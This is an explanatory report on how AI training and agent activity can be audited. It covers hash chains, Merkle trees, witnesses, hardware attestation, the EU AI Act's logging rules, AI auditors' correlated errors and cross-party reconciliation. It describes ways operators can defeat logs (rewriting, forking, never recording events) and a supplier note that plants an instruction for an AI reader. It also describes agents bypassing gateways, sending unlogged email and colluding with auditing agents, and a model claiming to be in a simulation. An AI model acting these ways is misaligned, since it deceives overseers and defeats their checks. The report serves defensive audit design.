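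Even the largest of these tests is small by industry standards. Training Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token. That is roughly an eightieth of what Shavit lists for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

### Why a true record doesn't settle how the model behaves

Even if all of this worked, and an auditor could be certain that a company had trained a model exactly as recorded in its transcript, the auditor would still have to find out what the resulting model does.

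Nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training data. Shavit notes that even the broad trends linking computing to performance don't reliably predict which abilities a model will have. Donaghy and colleagues accept that their audit removes no biases from a model, but they are too optimistic in saying it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor can be certain which 400 billion tokens the model was trained on, but no one can read that much text, and the model may have learned things from it that no reader would notice.

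Recomputation also fails to catch honest mistakes. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its training process barely exposed the chain of thought to the part that calculates rewards. Repeating that training from an accurate record would have reproduced the same weights, with the same fault, and the record would have passed. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to read the code and trace what information the reward calculation could access. A verified record makes that reading worthwhile because the auditor knows the company ran that code.

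A training record can't reveal configuration drift either, because a company can change a model's instructions, filters and tools without any training.

An auditor could also study behaviour by using verified checkpoints as starting points for experiments. Anthropic did this with a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and measured an effect that a transcript alone would not have shown. An outside auditor could make the same kind of comparison if it had the checkpoints, permission to continue the training, and enough computing power.

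## What tamper-evident logs prove and what they leave out

An auditor can test a training record by repeating some of the training, but nobody can repeat what an AI agent did on the live internet last week. The log may be the only detailed evidence of it. If engineers have made the log tamper-evident, an auditor can tell very reliably whether anyone has changed it since. But an unaltered log can still be false or incomplete, and both gaps that Anthropic found in 2026 involved incomplete logs.

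### Hash chains, with a four-event example

A hash function produces the short digital fingerprints, called hashes, that the training checks above rely on. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits for an input of any size. Some inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has published two that share a SHA-256 hash. If a file's hash matches the one an auditor wrote down last month, the auditor can safely assume the file hasn't changed.

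In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th event, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, often all zeros. The latest hash therefore depends on the whole log so far. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different logs can end in the same hash only if someone has found two different inputs to H that produce the same output.

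A toy version can be checked by hand. Each event has a code number. To get the next hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the event's code and keep the last three digits. The starting hash is zero.

| Event | Code | Honest log | Someone alters event 2 and recomputes the rest | The software never writes event 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run starts | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2. Model contacts an outside server | 583 | 467 | 002 (new code: 118) | No entry |
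| 3. Model saves a file | 264 | 533 | 278 | 148 |
| 4. Run ends | 907 | 638 | 853 | 943 |

Suppose an employee changes event 2 to "model contacts the practice server" (code 118) and leaves everything else alone. The auditor multiplies 412 by 7, adds 118 and gets 002, but the log has 467, so the chain is broken. If the employee also recomputes the later hashes, the log is consistent again and ends in 853. Only someone who knows it used to end in 638 will notice.

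If the software never wrote event 2, the log's final hash is 943 and every step verifies correctly. No other final hash ever existed to compare it with, so the auditor has no sign that anything is missing.

The toy function would be useless in practice because it has only 1,000 possible hashes, and adding 1,000 to a code doesn't change its hash. A real hash function removes that weakness, but the event would still be missing from the log.

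### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor has to work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes each entry separately, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a four-entry tree, the operator supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor repeats the hashing with these and checks that the result matches the root.

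The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. If all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search were in one tree, proving that a given transcript belonged to it would take 29 hashes, less than a kilobyte in total, and the auditor would not need to see any other transcript.

In the New York Times case, OpenAI could have given the publishers the root of a hash tree of the 20 million conversations on the day they were chosen. The publishers could then have spotted every replacement without reading anyone's chats. The root could not have brought back the conversations OpenAI had deleted, because nobody can reconstruct a text from its hash.

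*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes logging software for AI agents. The software chains the events, builds a tree for every 100 of them and chains the roots together. It adds about 48 millionths of a second per event, and each entry takes 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging.

In one test, a simulated log of 10,000 events was altered at ten different positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last event because no later hash depended on it, but adding hash trees exposed that edit too. However, the simulated attacker did not recompute the other hashes. An operator with full control of the log would recompute them, and then neither the chain nor the trees would expose the edits.

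### Four kinds of cheating

The kind of log an auditor needs depends on who might cheat and how. A hash chain or hash tree is enough to detect tampering by an intruder or employee who edits an old entry but can't replace the latest hash.

An operator who can rewrite the whole chain is harder to catch, because the auditor needs an earlier hash that the operator can't change. One way to secure that hash is through a witness, an outside organisation that regularly receives the latest hash, checks that the new log only adds to the old one, and signs the result. Another is to publish the hash where many people keep copies, such as on a blockchain. In the example, a witness that had signed 638 would expose the log ending in 853. The operator can still rewrite anything the witness has not yet seen, so sending hashes more often leaves less open to rewriting. Somebody would also have to watch for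 late hashes, because the operator could delay sending them.

An operator can also keep two complete logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each log is consistent, so neither reader can detect this fork alone. Kao calls the theorem about final hashes "non-equivocation", the usual name for protection against this, but the theorem only rules out two histories with the same final hash. A dishonest operator would give each reader a different final hash. The readers have to compare the hashes they received or check them against the same public record. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain and trees exposed none of ten such forks and publication exposed all ten.

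Even publication fails if the operator runs two recorders and sends some readers to one and some to the other. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore propose that the operator announce in advance, for example in a signed statement, which recorder is official and where it publishes.

None of this helps if the operator records false events from the start. If the software had written "model contacts the practice server" on the day, the log would have ended in 853 and the witness would have signed that value. The main defence is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of which program is writing the log.

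| What the cheat does | What can expose it | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an entry later | A hash chain or Merkle tree | That the latest hash is genuine |
| Rewrites the whole chain | An earlier hash held by a witness or published | That the witness is honest, and received the hash before the rewriting |
| Shows different logs to different readers | Readers who compare hashes, or one public record | That all the readers compare, or look in the same place |
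| Records false events from the start | Hardware attestation, in part | The chip, its maker, the logging program and the information that reaches it |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest attack it can survive and gives attested records the top grade.

### What attestation adds

Some chips have a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The auditor compares this hash with the hash of a version they have inspected. If the key for signing log entries exists only inside the protected area, an operator who swaps in a rigged logging program can't produce valid signatures.

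Even when the auditor knows which program wrote the log, the program may have recorded something false, because it gets its information through the operator's network and clock. If the operator has given an outside server the practice server's name, a correctly working program will record a visit to the outside server as a visit to the practice server. Attackers have also found side channels into protected areas, which let them work out secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

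Attestation can also miss problems caused by settings. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety rules for AI systems that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and no warning of this. Attesting the package would not have revealed the problem, so they want auditors to record which rules were running. Anthropic's contractor gap also came from a setting. An attestation would have exposed it only if the chip's measurement had included that setting and someone had understood what it did.

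Tamper-evident logs also don't check whether what a model writes is true. A hash chain would have perfectly preserved Mythos 5's claims about being in a simulation. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave written reasoning out of their log, partly because it differs between models and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. This keeps the model's excuses from misleading a reader, but it also prevents an auditor from seeing any doubts the model wrote down, such as those Mythos 5 recorded early in its run.

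### When a blockchain is worth it

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold and extend under shared rules, so no single participant can easily change old entries. Publishing hashes on a blockchain spares the parties from having to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Anyone with the log entry and its proof can check the entry, even if the operator has gone out of business.

It can also be cheap, because one published root covers a whole batch of events. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of protecting 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

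| Events per published hash | Time in which the operator can still rewrite | Cost on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These prices depend on fees that change a great deal, but on the cheaper network cost is hardly an objection.

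A more ambitious design makes the blockchain control the action as well as record it. In *Who Audits the Auditor?*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) designed a payment system in which a program on the blockchain releases money only after it has recorded a fraud score and the managers' approvals. In a simulated attack, a finance manager approved five suspicious payments and then wanted to delete the warnings. The manager could delete them from an ordinary system, but they remained on the blockchain.

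This is the strongest argument for a blockchain because it also deals with missing entries. A payment that skips the log doesn't go through. But this works because the blockchain holds the money, whereas an AI agent can open a web page without using a blockchain. A developer could require every action to pass a checkpoint, but the auditor would then have to trust that there was no way around it.

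Speed is also a problem. This system handled about 200 payments a minute. At that rate, recording 481 million transcripts would take about four and a half years, even with only one entry per transcript. Developers would have to go back to publishing one hash for a large batch, which gives up the control over individual actions.

The main argument against blockchains is that simpler tools do most of the same things. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, they think a shared public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral witness, such as two companies whose agents have worked together and caused harm. Two of the three researchers work at a cryptoeconomics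 research institute, so they deserve credit for recommending it so narrowly. However, they compared the options by reasoning alone, without testing the alternatives against their own system.

An AI developer already has a contract with its auditor, so it could send the auditor a hash of its logs every few minutes. The best reason to publish the hash as well is that an auditor who depends on the developer's fees might agree to replace an inconvenient one, as the auditors in Gujarat adjusted inconvenient readings. A public blockchain does not depend on any one client. Sending the hash to two or three unrelated organisations would give much the same protection.

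Someone has to keep the log itself, wherever the hash is stored. If the developer loses the only copy, the published hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it. Wang's system avoids this by storing the fraud scores and the reasons for them on the blockchain, but a blockchain would be a bad place to store private conversations.

### Entries that never reach the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If someone removes a whole batch of 100 events, the chain of roots has a visible gap, but a single event that never reached the recorder leaves no trace. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the missing event if the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

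Entries can go missing without any dishonesty. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that checks an AI agent's commands before they run and logs every decision. When the tests ran one at a time, the log was complete. When several processes wrote to it at once, some of their entries disappeared:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
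| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were torn, meaning only part of each entry survived. The software that read the log skipped torn lines without warning, so nobody would have known about them without a separate check.

Jing fixed the loss with a lock that let only one process write at a time and made sure each entry had reached the disk. Nothing went missing in five repeats at each level, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. The exact percentages probably don't apply elsewhere, since they come from one Windows computer and a plain file. But developers now run large teams of agents, so it is normal for many processes to write to an AI log at once. A test with one agent would not reveal the problem.

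A hash chain would have caught only some of these losses. If two processes both read the same latest hash and each add an entry, the chain splits, and the next check fails. If an entry is lost before any other process reads its hash, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the problem by sending all entries through a single writer. An auditor can test for missing entries by triggering a known number of events at a busy time and counting the entries. To find a real event that is missing, the auditor needs a record that someone else kept.

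### Valid hashes of partial readings

A record can also be incomplete because the software stopped reading too early. Ghanem and Al-Bander report figures from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification services. By 12 October 2026, Certisyn had read 3,413 public addresses 4,734 times and hashed what it found. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might not have read the whole page. For 74 of them, the tool stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit, and for the other eight it cut off compressed data at that limit.

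Each of these hashes was correct for the part that the tool had read, and a witness could have signed it and a chip could have attested to it. But if someone had later changed the page beyond the first eight megabytes, the hash would have stayed the same, and a reader would have concluded that the page was unchanged.

In the same data, the hashes of 298 pages changed between readings. Of these pages, 294 still had the same number of bytes, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed almost 99 per cent of the changes that the hashes caught. This is a reason for auditors to use hashes rather than rely on a log's size or line count to confirm that it is intact. The figures are the company's own and describe web pages, so they don't show how often AI logs have these faults.

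Hillier's remedy, which Ghanem and Al-Bander have adopted, is to attach a declared-scope statement to every record that an audit's conclusions depend on. The statement covers:

- whether the observation finished
- the population it came from
- what it left out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion.

For a truncated page, the statement would be that reading stopped at 8,388,608 bytes. If a record has no such statement, the auditor may use it to draw conclusions only about the part observed. The audit report would also include the share of important records that have the statement.

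This would take little effort and be useful. If Anthropic had attached such a statement to its July search, it would have answered in advance several of the questions Casar asked about the 141,006 runs. The statement would not have listed the batch that the search missed, because Anthropic didn't know it was missing. But a precise description of the population might still have helped someone notice the gap by comparing it with a full list of test runs. The statement should also describe what the check compared, because none of the three items would show that a check had compared only lengths.

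### The EU's logging duty

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to recognising when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation.

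The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider largely decides which events are relevant.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly,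 but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes. That can be too short, since Anthropic found the January break-in only in August. The Act's retention requirement would not have covered that test, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of the break-in left to search.

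Article 12 does not require tamper evidence, as both Bindschaedler and colleagues and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. A provider could comply with it by keeping logs in an ordinary text file that its own administrators can edit. Technical standards may eventually require more, but they are late, which is one of the reasons the European Parliament and Council gave for the postponement. In the meantime, a customer who wants logs with an outside witness will have to require that in the contract.

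## Auditing an AI agent with another AI: a procurement example

At the scale of Anthropic's September search, an AI does most of the log reading. Outside auditors are starting to work in a similar way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the free tokens it received for the November assessment mostly for data analysis, so METR presumably used Claude to help analyse the data about Claude.

An AI auditor can read everything, but it may have the same weaknesses as the system it audits. If both run on the same model, a trick that fools one will often fool the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that audit rules don't address this because they define independence in terms of people and money. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, defines an independent auditor without reference to the software the auditor uses.

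### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The components include the AI model, the tools it uses, its safety filters and the computers it runs on.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
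|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model and version, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | A log provider that invents records before a witness signs them |
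| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and not the route to the data | Only someone who can break the attestation hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator's auditor used the auditee's own model to review the agent's account of itself, the grades would be 3, 0 and 0, so the audit would get a 0.

A company that won't disclose which model its system is built on scores at most 1 for components. This precaution is sensible because models can be related without outsiders knowing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting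 them.

A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of these components, so the check gets a 3. A simple program with fixed rules can also get a 3 if it doesn't read the data through the agent's tools.

### The procurement agent under three audits

The paper's example is an AI agent in a company's purchasing department. The agent compares each purchase order with the supplier's invoice and the record of goods received, flags any mismatch and drafts findings. If the company ordered 100 chairs, received 80 and got a bill for 100, the agent should flag the mismatch. Ghanem and Al-Bander reasoned through what each audit could detect, without building the agent or running the audits.

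In the self-report, the agent writes a monthly statement about the mismatches it found. In the internal audit, the company's audit team has a second agent repeat the matching. This agent uses the same model family and data connections as the first, and logs that an operator can edit. In the outside audit, a separate firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program. The purchasing agent also runs on attested hardware, and an outside witness signs its log.

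| Fault | Self-report (0, 0, 0) | Internal audit (1, 0, 1) | Outside audit (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a mismatch | Cannot detect it | May detect it, but tends to fall for the same note | Has a good chance of detecting it |
| A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with altered payee details | Detects it only if the agent noticed | May detect it, but tends to miss what the agent missed | Detects it by fixed rule |
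| An operator rewrites the log of mismatches afterwards | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Detects it |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly agree to suppress a finding | Does not arise, with only one agent | Cannot detect it | Removes the shared vendor and tools that make it easy |

The internal audit involves a real audit team and a second agent, but its overall grade is 0, the same as the self-report's. Suppose the supplier writes in its note, to any AI reading it, that a manager has already approved the difference. The second agent reads the same note and runs on much the same model, so it will probably accept the claim too. Better-paid or more diligent staff wouldn't fix that unless they checked some invoices themselves.

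The outside audit's fixed-rule program catches the altered payee only if someone has written a rule for it, and the hidden instruction could still fool the other vendor's model.

### How often both systems miss the same fault

Let p_A be the probability that the agent misses a fault and p_B the probability that the auditor misses it. If the two misses are independent, the probability that both miss is p_A × p_B. If they have a correlation of ρ (rho), it is

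p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B))

The added term follows from the definition of correlation. The square root is the product of the two events' standard deviations, and multiplying it by ρ gives their covariance, which is the joint probability minus what it would be if the events were independent.

Suppose each system misses 20 per cent of faults. The formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ:

| Correlation | Both miss the fault | Share of the agent's misses that the auditor catches |
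|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The auditor is equally good in every row, catching 80 per cent of all faults. Testing it alone would therefore not show how much it adds to the agent's own checks. (Ghanem and Al-Bander at one point describe p_A p_B as the chance that the outside audit catches the hidden instruction, but it is the chance that both systems miss it.)

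Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than one would expect. If every pair among *n* auditors has correlation ρ, their average judgement is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No panel, however large, is worth more than two.

This formula describes averages and votes, but an audit could instead investigate whenever any one panel member raises an alarm. How well that works depends on more than the correlation between pairs of reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander, following a criticism by Taiko Toeda, compared two models in which each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults and pairs have a correlation of about 0.44. Nine reviewers together still miss 4.6 per cent of faults in the model where some faults fool every reviewer, but only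 0.9 per cent in the model where faults merely vary in difficulty. An auditor would need to test panels of at least three reviewers to tell these cases apart.

### Correlations measured among AI judges

Researchers have measured correlated errors mostly in AI "judges", models that grade or label text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one item. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on similar tasks and got the equivalent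 of 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges.

Using models from different vendors helps, but it is unclear how much. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so better models won't necessarily make better panels. Li and colleagues improved their panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones whose errors overlapped less.

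Searching for planted errors is closer to auditing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new conversations found 43 per cent of the errors. One such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The comparison is also weak evidence because Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the model's original output.

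One cause of same-model leniency, rating work in the same conversation that produced it, is easy to remove. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own code. Models rated working code above faulty code about 99 per cent of the time in a new conversation, but 89 per cent of the time when they wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Telling a model in a new conversation that the code was its own had little effect. A company that uses an agent's own model to audit it should therefore at least start a new conversation, although this won't remove blind spots that come from training.

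A different kind of checker may help more than another language model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), an AI judge caught only 18 per cent of the cases in which an agent's working information had become corrupted, while a monitor that used no language model caught them all. But the judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal. These results support pairing a model with a fixed-rule program, as in the procurement example. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even AI models built specifically for making decisions still made errors that correlated with those of language models.

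### Where the 5.9 per cent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many of the agent's missed faults each audit would find. In their model, the internal audit would find 5.9 per cent of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, and none of the rewritten logs or secret agreements. These figures depend on assumed parameters and are not measurements of any audit.

The model assumes that the agent misses 10 per cent of faults and that 90 per cent of those misses have a cause that would also make a same-family auditor miss the fault. The second agent then catches 9.9 per cent of what the first one missed. The model also assumes that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what its agent finds, so 5.9 per cent of the missed faults are reported (0.6 × 9.9 per cent). Varying the two assumptions within ranges that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible gives results from 2.0 to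 15.7 per cent.

Even that range may be too pessimistic for ordinary faults. The 90 per cent assumption corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, but *SynthAVE* measured 0.53 within model families, which gives about 25 per cent in the same calculation. However, an attacker who writes an instruction to fool one model family could push the correlation well above what labelling tasks show.

The paper calls this arrangement a conventional internal audit, but its calculation doesn't count faults the human team finds itself. This leaves out ordinary audit work, such as pulling 50 invoices and telephoning the suppliers. The calculation also omits false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look perfect.

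### When one weak point sinks the audit

The reason for taking the lowest grade is that a cheat will attack the audit where it is weakest. The model allows a partial test of this rule because it gives a detection rate for every combination of grades. The "worst fault" column below shows the rate for whichever of the four faults an audit is least likely to detect.

| Audit, with grades for control, components and evidence | Overall grade | Worst fault | Average of the four |
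|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm that uses the agent's model family (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Regulator's auditor with unrelated components but editable logs (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 0% | 46.5% |
| Internal team with unrelated components and attested records (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 45.8% | 56.9% |
| Outside firm with unrelated components and attested records (2, 3, 3) | 2 | 77.3% | 83.7% |

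The regulator's audit fails if the operator has removed a mismatch from the only log, because even an excellent auditor cannot find it there. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured a similar effect in a simulated customer-support desk. An AI judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and some planted faults left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34 to 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the corresponding fault-free runs just as often. When the same model had better evidence and instructions to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 fault-free runs.

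The zero for secret agreements is less convincing. In the model, only tamper-evident records can expose such an agreement, but an unaltered ordinary log might expose one too.

Strength elsewhere can make up for a weakness that only lowers the odds. The internal team with unrelated components has a lower overall grade than the suggested minimum but a higher worst-case rate. It reports only 60 per cent of what it finds, but it finds 86 per cent of the hardest faults, so it reports about 52 per cent of them. The (2, 2, 2) audit reports 90 per cent of what it finds but finds 51 per cent of the hardest faults, so it reports about 46 per cent of them.

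This result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. The 86 per cent figure is based on the assumption that models from several vendors, working together, have almost no blind spots in common with the agent, which the measurements above make doubtful. If they do no better than the vendor diversity in the (2, 2, 2) audit, the internal team's rate falls to 30.6 per cent and the advantage disappears. The 90 per cent reporting rate for a firm paid by the auditee may also be too high. Auditors paid by the Gujarat plants reported about a third as many violations as the re-measurements found. If AI auditors were that lenient, the outside firm's rate would fall from 77.3 per cent to about 30 per cent.

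Taking the lowest grade is still much safer than averaging. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated the assurance calculated in the model in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades ranked audits slightly better than either, but the model's assurance is itself a product, the chance of catching a fault times the chance of reporting it, so the comparison doesn't show which rule fits real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander want reports to publish all three grades as well as the lowest, which would let readers distinguish the two very different audits that both got a 1.

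A low grade also weakens a report that finds no problems much more than one that finds some. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could score at most 1 for control, components or evidence, because the company used its own model to search its own logs. The four break-ins it confirmed were still real, and evidence in the transcripts and the affected companies' systems could confirm them. Its finding that there were no others depends much more on Claude's ability to recognise what another Claude model did wrong.

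The most useful addition for detecting rewritten logs may be a copy that the auditee never controlled. Such a copy usually exists in procurement, since the supplier keeps its own invoices and the bank keeps its own payment records.

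## Periodic central reconciliation of separately kept records

In AI development, too, other companies keep records of some of the same events as the developer. A cloud company bills for the chips a developer rents, a tool provider logs the requests it gets from an AI agent, and a testing contractor has its own list of the runs it hosted. A central body could collect these records at fixed intervals, compare them with the developer's and investigate the mismatches. "Periodic central reconciliation" is a description of this proposal, not an established term. Researchers use narrower terms for parts of it, such as "compute accounting" for comparing declared and measured computing.

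Its main attraction is that, unlike a hash chain, it can reveal events that never reached the developer's log.

| Activity | Developer's record | Record that someone else keeps | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Job logs | The cloud company's bills, the electricity meter | An undeclared job |
| An agent's use of an outside tool | The agent's transcript | The tool provider's request log | An action missing from the transcript |
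| Tests that a contractor hosts | The list of transcripts | The contractor's list of runs | A missing batch |
| Paid contractors' chats with a model | The log of safety-filter checks | The vendors' invoices | A platform where no filter ran |

The last two comparisons could have helped Anthropic in 2026. Irregular built the environment for the January test, so its own list of runs might have included the batch that Anthropic's July search missed. The vendors that supplied contractors presumably invoiced for eleven months of work on platforms that had no filter checks.

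### The procedure

A reconciliation would have five steps:

1. Fix the population. The central body decides in advance which systems, parties and dates the comparison covers, and what it leaves out.
2. Match entries. It pairs each event in one party's record with the same event in another's.
3. Compare totals. This covers activity that the parties measure but don't itemise, such as a month's computing.
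4. Explain differences. Someone finds a cause for each mismatch and supports it with evidence.
5. Escalate. A named person with the power to act takes over any mismatch that stays unexplained past a deadline.

Each party should send the central body a hash of its records before seeing any other party's records. Otherwise, a company whose log lacks an entry could add it after learning that another party has it.

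The matching step is harder than it sounds. Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, set out detailed rules for it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal and not a standard. It concerns AI agents that reach a database through a gateway, which is software that checks each request and writes a receipt for it. The database separately counts its own activity. Each item in the comparison gets one of five outcomes:

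| Outcome | What the records contain | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Activity in the database and a receipt for it | |
| Observed without receipt | Activity in the database, but no receipt | The gateway failed to save the receipt |
| Receipt without observation | A receipt, but no activity in the database | The database's counters restarted |
| Excluded | An item that a rule removed beforehand | Routine housekeeping |
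| Indeterminate | Too little evidence to decide | The two clocks disagree |

In one case Doğru measured, a receipt's timestamp was three seconds before a two-hour comparison period began. An exact comparison would have listed the access as having no receipt, which is also a sign of an agent bypassing the gateway. The draft therefore treats such items as indeterminate and forbids including them in a coverage percentage. If a counter goes down during the period, the whole period fails, so resetting the counters to hide something causes an error rather than a clean result.

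The draft matches receipts to database tables, not to individual requests, because one request can legitimately cause several operations. One receipt for a customer table therefore covers any number of further reads of that table in the same period, so an agent that read the table once through the gateway and a thousand times by bypassing the gateway would pass the reconciliation.

Even exact matching may not identify the cause of a discrepancy. In a case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed, hash-chained log verified correctly and listed three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway showed four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper classes the question as undecidable. The comparison still revealed the fourth email, which an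 auditor could not have found from the log alone.

### Separate books or one shared ledger

An auditor who reads only one company's records can't make these comparisons. *Cross Ledger Transaction Consistency for Financial Auditing*, by Koutsos, Tian and colleagues, describes the same problem in ordinary accounting. If two companies trade with each other and have different auditors, neither auditor can check that a sale in its client's books has a matching purchase in the other's. A company can therefore invent a sale that no customer recorded.

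Two cryptographic protocols were designed to let two companies' auditors check their clients' records against each other without either auditor seeing the other company's books. In one, a central committee gives each transaction between the companies a weight. Each auditor multiplies the amounts in its client's books by these weights, adds up the results and compares the total with the other auditor's.

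The weights stop errors from cancelling. Suppose one company records payments of 100 and 50, and the other records the same two payments as 80 and 70. Both totals are 150, so the plain sums match. With weights of 3 and 5, the sums are 550 and 590, which reveals the mismatch. The mismatch would stay hidden only if a company could predict the weights or was very lucky.

In tests with 1,024 organisations that each recorded a million transactions, this protocol took about 30 minutes per organisation, 39 minutes per auditor and four minutes for the committee. When two sums disagree, the committee has to investigate only those two companies. AI developers and cloud companies could compare job records in much the same way, though Koutsos and colleagues built the system for financial transactions and did not test it on AI logs.

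The usual alternative is a continuous shared ledger, in which all parties write to one record, so a mismatch is detected immediately instead of at the end of the month. But shared ledgers can require a lot of storage or be slow. In zkLedger, every participant stores everyone's transactions. A successor, MiniLedger, needs less storage but takes about five seconds to create one transaction among 100 banks.

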